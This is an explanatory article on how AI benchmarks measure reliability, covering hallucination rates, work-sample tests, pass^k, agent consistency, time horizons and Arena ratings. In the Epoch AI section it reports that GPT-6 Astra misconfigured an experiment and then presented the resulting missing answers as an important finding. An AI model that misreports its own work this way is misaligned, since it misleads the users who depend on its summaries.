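A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. It answers at most 8% of all the test's questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2, but a model that small probably achieves this by declining most questions. The rate can also get worse while a model improves. If a model answers 10% of questions wrongly and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its hallucination rate doubles from 25% to 50%, even though it makes the same number of errors and declines fewer questions.

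The 59% and the 12% both depend on which questions are in the test, so neither is an everyday error rate. Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that most models could answer, and dropping a question that a model gets right raises its share of wrong answers without any change in the model. People's own questions are probably easier on the whole. Suppose a user asks only factual questions, and the model knows the answer to 98% of them. If it guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, about 1.2% of its replies will be false. If it knows the answer to only 80%, about 12% will be false. The 98% and 80% are invented, and the model's tendency to guess may be different on everyday questions.

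The test's results do give some reassurance about leaked questions. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, so developers could have trained on them. When it compared 86 models in October 2026, their net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If many developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored higher on them.

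### Work samples

A second way to renew a benchmark is to take tasks from paid work. These tests come closer to what some users want from a model, but the answers are reports, designs or spreadsheets, so people usually have to grade them.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Graders from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

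The Remote Labor Index uses a similar standard. It consists of 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. People compare the AI's version of each project with the work a professional was paid for, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI's rate was 2.5%, or six projects, when the index was released in autumn 2025. The best AI on GDPval, which dates from the same autumn, scored nearly 50%. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, since many of the freelance projects require three-dimensional models, drawings or edited video, while office documents make up a large part of GDPval.

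The automation rate has since risen to 15.8%, or 38 projects, with Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the first result to October 2025 and the new ones to July 2026. It gives the top rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. A sixfold increase in nine months is too large to be chance, but the Center for AI Safety ran the newer models with better supporting software, so the models may account for only part of the increase.

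A client may still get a usable first draft from a project that falls short of a professional's version, so an automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean that a user will find 84% of the model's work useless. The projects are also much larger than a typical request to a chatbot. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A person at work also has to find out what the task is and whom to ask about it, so high scores would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

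Designers also disagree about which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard US list of occupations. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but it moves the test further from the mix of questions people actually ask, which matters for estimating everyday errors. Industry size is also a poor substitute for that mix, because people in some large industries use chatbots very little.

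### Failing by the item and failing by the task

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which covered six models and five kinds of task. Graders checked the output against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

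Hong and colleagues nevertheless count meeting 65% of the requirements as a failure, because an employee who handed in any of this work would have had to redo or revise it. The leading models thus failed 35% of the requirements and every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect a mistake in the set-up. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

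The following month, Hong tested a newer set of models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. Mantell and Stewart report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two models are roughly tied there. A user choosing between them by the index would have expected similar work from both.

It is uncertain whether the 17-point gap would be similar elsewhere, because the test covers one organisation's work. It also has only five kinds of task, so a 50-point difference on one of them would move the average by 10 points. Some of the weaknesses are probably more general. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for users to be careful about asking a model to check itself. However, two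 Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch AI's selection of tasks also pushes the results down. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI now partly automates, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but if designers remove every task that models master, the test will always show models failing, even as staff hand over more of their work.

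Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a test called GDP.pdf, which has questions about 100 long professional documents. Graders mark the answers against a total of 1,275 criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every one of its criteria. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 33.2%. If there is one task per document, each task has about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion independently with probability *p* would pass a task with probability of about p¹³, so a pass rate of 33.2% implies that *p* is about 92%. Failures tend to cluster, so the true figure could be lower, but a model that fails two tasks in three may still meet around nine criteria in ten. The pass rate matters more to a lawyer who needs every clause right, and the share of criteria met matters more to someone who wants a quick overview.

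### Whether maintainers would merge the code

SWE-bench Verified grades code with automatic tests alone. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to merge it (add it to the official version). *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much difference this review makes. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 pieces of AI-written code for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written the code.

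Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR set a baseline by having them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

Across five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 56% of the attempts passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have merged about 21%. Dividing by the baseline raises the merge rate to roughly 31%, and METR puts the average gap after adjustment at 24 percentage points. So about half of the code that passed the tests still wasn't good enough to merge.

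The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 solutions. The true approval rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. The basic finding holds across that range. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found an exception on only one, although OpenAI's audit had found many tests that were too strict. Correcting for the exceptions barely changed METR's results.

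Some of the rejections would not matter to someone who uses the software. Maintainers turned some code down for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which mainly makes later work harder. Other code passed the tests but had problems a user would notice, because it broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that code which would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.

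METR cautions that the study doesn't establish that the models couldn't have met the standard, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR found some sign that approval was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a large margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study dates from the autumn of 2025, and current ones may do much better.

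Benchmark designers have since started to judge code by whether a maintainer would merge it. FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks that Artificial Analysis now runs, is graded this way, so a high score on it should mean more to programmers than a high score on SWE-bench Verified.

### Renewed rankings and untested requests

Harder tests separate the top models again, but they can stop doing so long before any model reaches a perfect score. Around the end of 2025, the first and fifth models on Humanity's Last Exam were 11.4 points apart. By the following summer, the top two were 0.6 points apart, or 15 questions out of 2,500. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, yet both models still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

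Tests of real work can also produce conflicting rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, but Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, even though it did poorly there in software engineering. Each ranking may be right for the work it covers. A company choosing a model would learn more from trying the candidates on a few dozen of its own tasks than from either ranking.

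The hardest tests are expensive to run, which limits what testers can learn from them about reliability. ARC Prize spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each of GPT-6 Astra's runs. At such prices, testers seldom repeat a run often enough to measure how much a model's results vary. Users encounter this variation when the same request works one day and fails the next.

Ordinary requests are the largest omission from these tests, and strong models still make mistakes on them. A new model can also get worse at one task while its overall score rises. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of nine difficult evaluations. But it scored 14 points lower on a separate test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Artificial Analysis caught that decline because it happened to test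 for it, but a similar decline in everyday summaries and emails could easily go unnoticed.

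## Easy questions asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each item. The average score can hide different patterns of failure, as NIST found with its two sets of reasoning problems. A model that always fails the same ten items out of 100 scores about the same as one with a 10% chance of failing each item. Only users of the first model can learn which requests to avoid.

Telling these models apart takes repeated attempts, which are expensive on the hardest tests but cheap on easy questions.

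### At least once and every time

Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that every attempt succeeds is

pass^k = pᵏ

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal *p*. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. At *p* = 0.97, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is above 99.99%. The chance that every attempt succeeds is 89% for four attempts and 61% for sixteen.

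Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of some code and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company that sends a model's replies straight to its customers. Both measures change with the number of attempts, but the error rate per reply stays at 3% in this example.

### Failures that cluster on a few items

These formulas give the wrong answer for a whole benchmark if some items are harder for the model than others. The correct pass^k is the average of pᵏ over the items, which is never lower than the average *p* raised to the power *k*. Uneven difficulty therefore raises pass^k, and it lowers pass@k because asking again doesn't help with an item that the model always fails.

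The three invented models below all get 97% of single attempts right. The last column assumes that someone sorts the items into random groups of four and tries each item four times.

| Pattern of failures | At least one of four attempts right | All four right | All sixteen right in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item fails 3% of the time | over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 6% of items fail half the time | 99.6% | 94% | 79% |
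| 3% of items always fail | 97% | 97% | 89% |

### How Humanity's First Exam works

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, applies both measures to 544 easy prompts. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

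Kelly and colleagues based the list of skills on failures people had shared on social media, then wrote new seeds. Each seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and it had to be surprising that a leading model would fail it. Five models tried each seed four times, and at least one of the 20 attempts had to fail. Variants also needed at least one failure, from a panel expanded to seven models.

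This produced 315 families, each with five prompts at that stage. Four people then tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people had solved the seed. An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 for ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers and similar faults. Selecting for failures evidently picked up bad questions here too, as it does on harder exams.

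Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that sixteen attempts all succeed, four at each prompt in a family. If *c* of the six replies to a prompt are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *c*. This equals 1 when all six replies are right, 1/3 when five are, 1/15 when four are, and 0 otherwise. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four prompts to get the family's score, then average over families. One wrong reply out of 24 therefore cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

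### Can, and always does

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the sixteen attempts succeeds, was 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%.

The table gives results for those five and three others at the highest reasoning effort tested. The column for independent failures shows the single-attempt score raised to the sixteenth power.

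| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen, if failures were independent | All sixteen, measured (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 49% | 80.5% |
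| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 34% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Every model did much better than it would have if its failures were independent, so the failures must cluster. They do so mostly on single prompts and only slightly on whole families. If the four prompts in a family failed independently of each other, Gemini 4 Carbon's 93.8% for a single prompt would give 77.4% for a family, close to the measured 80.5%. A model that fails one prompt will usually pass the other prompts in that family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts.

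Kelly and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect family pass@4 that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. But that measure is lenient, because a model that always failed three prompts in a family and always passed the fourth would score 100%. Results for single prompts are a better test. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of prompts right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% every time, a difference of 0.4 points. Nearly all its errors came from about 11 prompts that it got wrong on almost every attempt, so a user who asked again would seldom get a better answer. For GPT-6 Luna, the difference was 24.5 points, so it often failed prompts it could solve. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it sometimes passed.

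Some of the persistent failures may be due to errors in the reference answers. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Such an error could explain that pattern, although this prompt had passed the audit. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, it flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. If those were spread evenly across models, they would make up about an eighth of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors.

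### How the selection of prompts affects the rates

The top five models got about 3% of single attempts wrong, but ordinary easy questions would produce fewer errors. Suppose there are 1,000 easy prompts, and models always answer 900 correctly and get each of the other 100 wrong one time in ten. The overall failure rate is 1%. A filter that keeps only prompts with at least one error in 20 attempts would remove all 900 and keep about 88 of the other 100, and the failure rate on the remaining prompts would be 10%. The real exam's failure rate may be inflated by more or less than the tenfold in this example. Kelly and colleagues report how many seeds survived their filter but not how many they tried.

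The filter alone doesn't explain the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. None of the 18 models was on the panels that chose the prompts, and 16 of them came out after the prompts were finished, yet most still passed some prompts on one try and failed them on another. The filter does affect the size of the gap, which would be smaller on prompts that models rarely fail.

People make mistakes on these questions too. On the seeds that stayed in the exam, individual people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-attempt scores of the top 12 models in the full exam. If anything, this figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped the seeds that people found hardest. People tried each seed only once and never saw the variants, so there is no human family pass^4 to compare with the models'. Among all 315 candidate seeds, people were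 most accurate on visual tasks and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models showed the reverse order. A model's mistakes can therefore seem absurd even when it makes fewer than a person would.

### Pictures, effort and newer models

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, which partly explains that share, but models also did worse on those prompts. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures. Someone who only types questions would see fewer of these failures than someone who uploads photographs and charts.

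In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, an error that a user could easily miss. In 8% of wrong replies, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle that the researchers had altered. A language model assigned these labels, but labeling by a second model gave almost the same share of visual errors, 72%.

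Lowering reasoning effort reduced reliability much more on text than on pictures. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on single attempts rose from 2.2% to 5.1%, and its family pass^4 fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Family pass^4 fell from 98.3% to 57.2% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 90.2% to 83.7% on visual ones. People who use a quick, cheap setting may therefore get noticeably less reliable answers than they would expect from the headline results.

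Reliability on these prompts has improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model also not on the panel, got 87.2% of single attempts right and had a family pass^4 of 54.2%. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 97.3% and 86.9%, with an error rate per reply almost four-fifths lower.

### Agents that repeat the same job

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Kelly and colleagues took pass^k from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests such as refunds and booking changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

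For each task, they turned the success rate *p* over the five runs into a consistency score:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds gets a consistency score of 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, including those that could often solve the tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected many agents more than simulated technical faults did.

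Their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The consistency formula may be part of the reason. An agent that goes from zero successes in five attempts to four has become much more useful, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it rises only when an agent succeeds more often. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that did best on Humanity's First Exam, so the slow trend may not have continued.

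How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews each result, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

Some newer agent tests don't measure consistency, because repeated runs cost too much. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which has agents build customer-service agents, allows one attempt at each of its 53 tasks and lists the unmeasured variation between attempts as a limitation.

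### Asking for something unsafe more than once

A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply the next time. Safety benchmarks usually run each prompt one to three times, which is too few to find rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, three attempts have a 3% chance of producing a failure, and it takes about 300 attempts to reach a 95% chance.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a shallow test with a deeper one on about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk. The shallow test took three replies to each prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. The deeper test sampled the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero and at two higher temperatures. Models with similar scores on the shallow test sometimes had substantially different failure rates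 on the deeper one.

Some of these differences may come from higher temperatures rather than repetition. Broadwater also counts any reply that isn't both safe and coherent as a failure, so the failures include harmless gibberish. The estimates treat replies as independent, and if they aren't, Broadwater warns, the margins of error may be too narrow.

### Success thresholds in METR's time horizons

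METR's measure of what agents can do includes a required success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the model is usually much faster. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work on its own.

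METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success against human time. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80%, or

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

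GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's report on the model for an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 50% horizon was therefore more than five times as long as the 80% horizon.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures therefore cluster on particular long tasks, as they do on particular easy questions, and an agent's record on a particular kind of job is a better guide to how it will do than the average for jobs of that length.

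Even an 80% success rate is too low for much real work. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't report such figures because the data can't support them. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so even the 80% horizon depends partly on results for much longer tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

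The shape of the curve is also uncertain in the range that matters for high reliability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If a model's 80% horizon falls in that range, as GPT-5's did, a small change in its success rate could change the horizon a lot.

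Longer horizons are uncertain for a different reason. The best models have nearly saturated the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The added tasks help rank the strongest agents, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks.

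## Informal tests and preference votes

Most people judge a new model without any benchmark. They try a few favourite prompts or a trick question, use the model for an afternoon, and look at screenshots of its mistakes. Researchers call this vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media and found that 82% had tested models this way. They most often tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' replies side by side. When judging a reply, 92% looked at correctness and 59% at clarity. Nearly all the volunteers were AI specialists or other technical users, so the general public may test models differently.

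### Why twenty prompts are too few

People usually send a model about 20 requests in their first afternoon with it. A model that fails 2% of requests has a 67% chance of getting through 20 without a failure (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and one that fails 5% still has a 36% chance.

The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a run without failures. For a true rate *p*, setting the chance of *n* clean tries, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for *p* gives

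p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of *n* tries therefore rules out only error rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

| Prompts tried | Chance of no failure at a 2% error rate | Chance of no failure at a 5% error rate | Highest plausible rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 15% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.2% | below 0.01% | 1% |

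Small trials were better at telling models apart when models failed more often. Suppose one model fails 50% of a tester's prompts and another fails 20%. With 20 prompts each, the worse model will fail more of them about 97% of the time. If the rates drop to 5% and 2%, the worse model is still two and a half times as likely to fail on each prompt, but it will have more failures in only about half of trials. The models will tie in 35% of trials, and the better one will look worse in 14%. The tester would need nearly 600 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

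The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what the user will ask later. Favourite prompts are not a random sample, so someone who reuses them for years mostly learns how models handle those prompts.

### From strawberry to cranberry

In the summer of 2024, "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" became the best-known trick question for chatbots. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT answered two, then repeated that answer after the user spelled out the word and counted three. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. At that rate, a few such questions were enough to expose the weakness.

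*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models could answer the question when a user asked it directly, but small changes, such as misspelling the word, could still cause errors. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question. In December 2025, Dataconomy reported that the new GPT-5.2 still counted two. Both reports may be correct, since a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts.

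In April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could finally count the letters in "strawberry". Users quickly tried "cranberry", which also has three r's. One user got an answer of one, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports an answer of two from GPT-5.5. Like a leaked benchmark item, the "strawberry" question had become a poor test of letter counting. GPT-5.5 is now several releases old, so its mistake is weak evidence about current models.

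The usual explanation for the failure is that models process text in chunks called tokens, which may contain several letters. *CharBench* (2025), a systematic test of tasks such as counting letters, found that accuracy depended strongly on how often the letter appeared in the word and less on how the word was split into tokens. Testing "strawberry" alone could not have revealed this pattern.

### The pelican on a bicycle

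Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture described in code. In his talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he said he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found the usual benchmarks and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying.

The first drawings of pelicans riding bicycles, from October 2024, were junk. A year later, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) found that even the best models' pelicans were still laughably bad, and few models could draw a bicycle frame correctly. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a drawing good enough to use as an illustration. Willison meant the test as a joke, but for most of this period the models that drew better pelicans were also more useful in general.

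That connection no longer held in April 2026. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) compared pelican drawings from a model running on his laptop and Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. The laptop model drew the better pelican, and also did better on a backup test, a flamingo riding a unicycle. Willison very much doubted that it was the more useful model. A month later, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) concluded that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark". His October posts under the tag *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (Willison, 2026) mostly describe good drawings with small faults. Meta's Muse Wonder left one bar out of the bicycle frame, and Kimi K3.1 Pro drew both of the pelican's legs on the same side.

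The improvement might have come from developers training on this prompt. Castillo (2026) tested this in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* by having seven models draw each of 48 combinations of animals and vehicles three times. A model grader rated the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations, and no model drew it significantly better than its drawings of pelicans on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles would predict.

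These results make heavy training on the exact prompt unlikely, but the margins of error were about 0.6 points, so a small boost could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also couldn't detect training on SVG drawings in general, which would improve every combination. Willison knows that Google's staff have worked on SVG drawing. That work improves the drawings without improving the model at anything else, which would be enough to stop the quality of a model's pelican from indicating how useful the model is.

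### What a viral failure shows

In early 2026, another trick question spread online: if a car wash is 50 or 100 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times without further instructions, and it failed every time. By the rule of three, its success rate on that prompt was probably below 15%. When Jo had the model set out the situation and the task before answering, it succeeded 85% of the time.

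This is strong evidence about one prompt, but it gives almost no information about the everyday error rate. That rate is a weighted sum, in which the car-wash question has a failure rate *f* close to 1 but a share of use *w* close to zero.

Screenshots of failures are even less informative, because people choose which replies to post. ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If one in a million had drawn an absurd reply, people would have had 18,000 a week to choose from, and at one in a thousand, they would have had 18 million. Either rate could fill social media with screenshots, so seeing them barely helps to tell the two apart. How many people share a failure depends more on how funny it is than on how common such failures are, and people rarely post correct answers to routine questions, such as converting ounces to grams.

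A genuine screenshot proves that the error can happen, but it may go out of date quickly. When TechRadar tried the car-wash question in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended walking, but Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car had to be taken there. Grok's reply also mentioned that the question had become a popular test for AI. A correct answer from a model that recognises the question is weak evidence that it would handle an unfamiliar one.

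### Faults that informal testers found first

Informal tests are bad at measuring how often models fail, but they can be good at finding new kinds of failure. Someone who plays with a model can follow up on an odd answer, while a benchmark includes only the questions its designers thought of. Humanity's First Exam began with such discoveries, and Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks had hidden these weaknesses. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) treats the car-wash mistake as an example of a more general fault, salience bias. The stated distance draws the model's attention away from the unstated need to bring the car.

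Users also test for things that benchmarks leave out. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks miss, they most often chose how well a model fits their workflow and style. These impressions don't prove that the scores were wrong, and some probably came from small samples. But people who try a model on their own tasks are at least weighting those tasks correctly for their own use.

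### How blind votes become ratings

The website Arena, formerly LMArena, collects informal judgments on a much larger scale. It began as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types any prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Hiding the models' names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people judge billions of dollars of investment by the scores.

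Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating *R* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software then finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never matched directly, as long as a chain of other matches connects them. The method assumes that preferences are consistent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. It also assumes that the matches are a fair sample of each model's performance.

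Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead only about 53%. An 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 2,400 direct votes between the two models. A four-point gap would require about 59,000.

Ratings are also a poor measure of error rates. Suppose voters notice every error and otherwise choose at random. If one model fails 1% of prompts and another fails 5%, the first will win about 52% of the votes and lead by 14 rating points. The lead would be the same if the two failed 41% and 45% of prompts, because the votes depend only on the difference between the rates. Real voters miss many errors, which would shrink the lead.

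### The spread among the top models

The leading models are now so close that a typical voter would hardly notice a difference in quality. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Arena's ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026. The last column of the table applies the Bradley-Terry formula to those ratings.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Wins for the leader against it |
|---|---|---|---|
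| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 53% |
| 18 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1490 | 55% |

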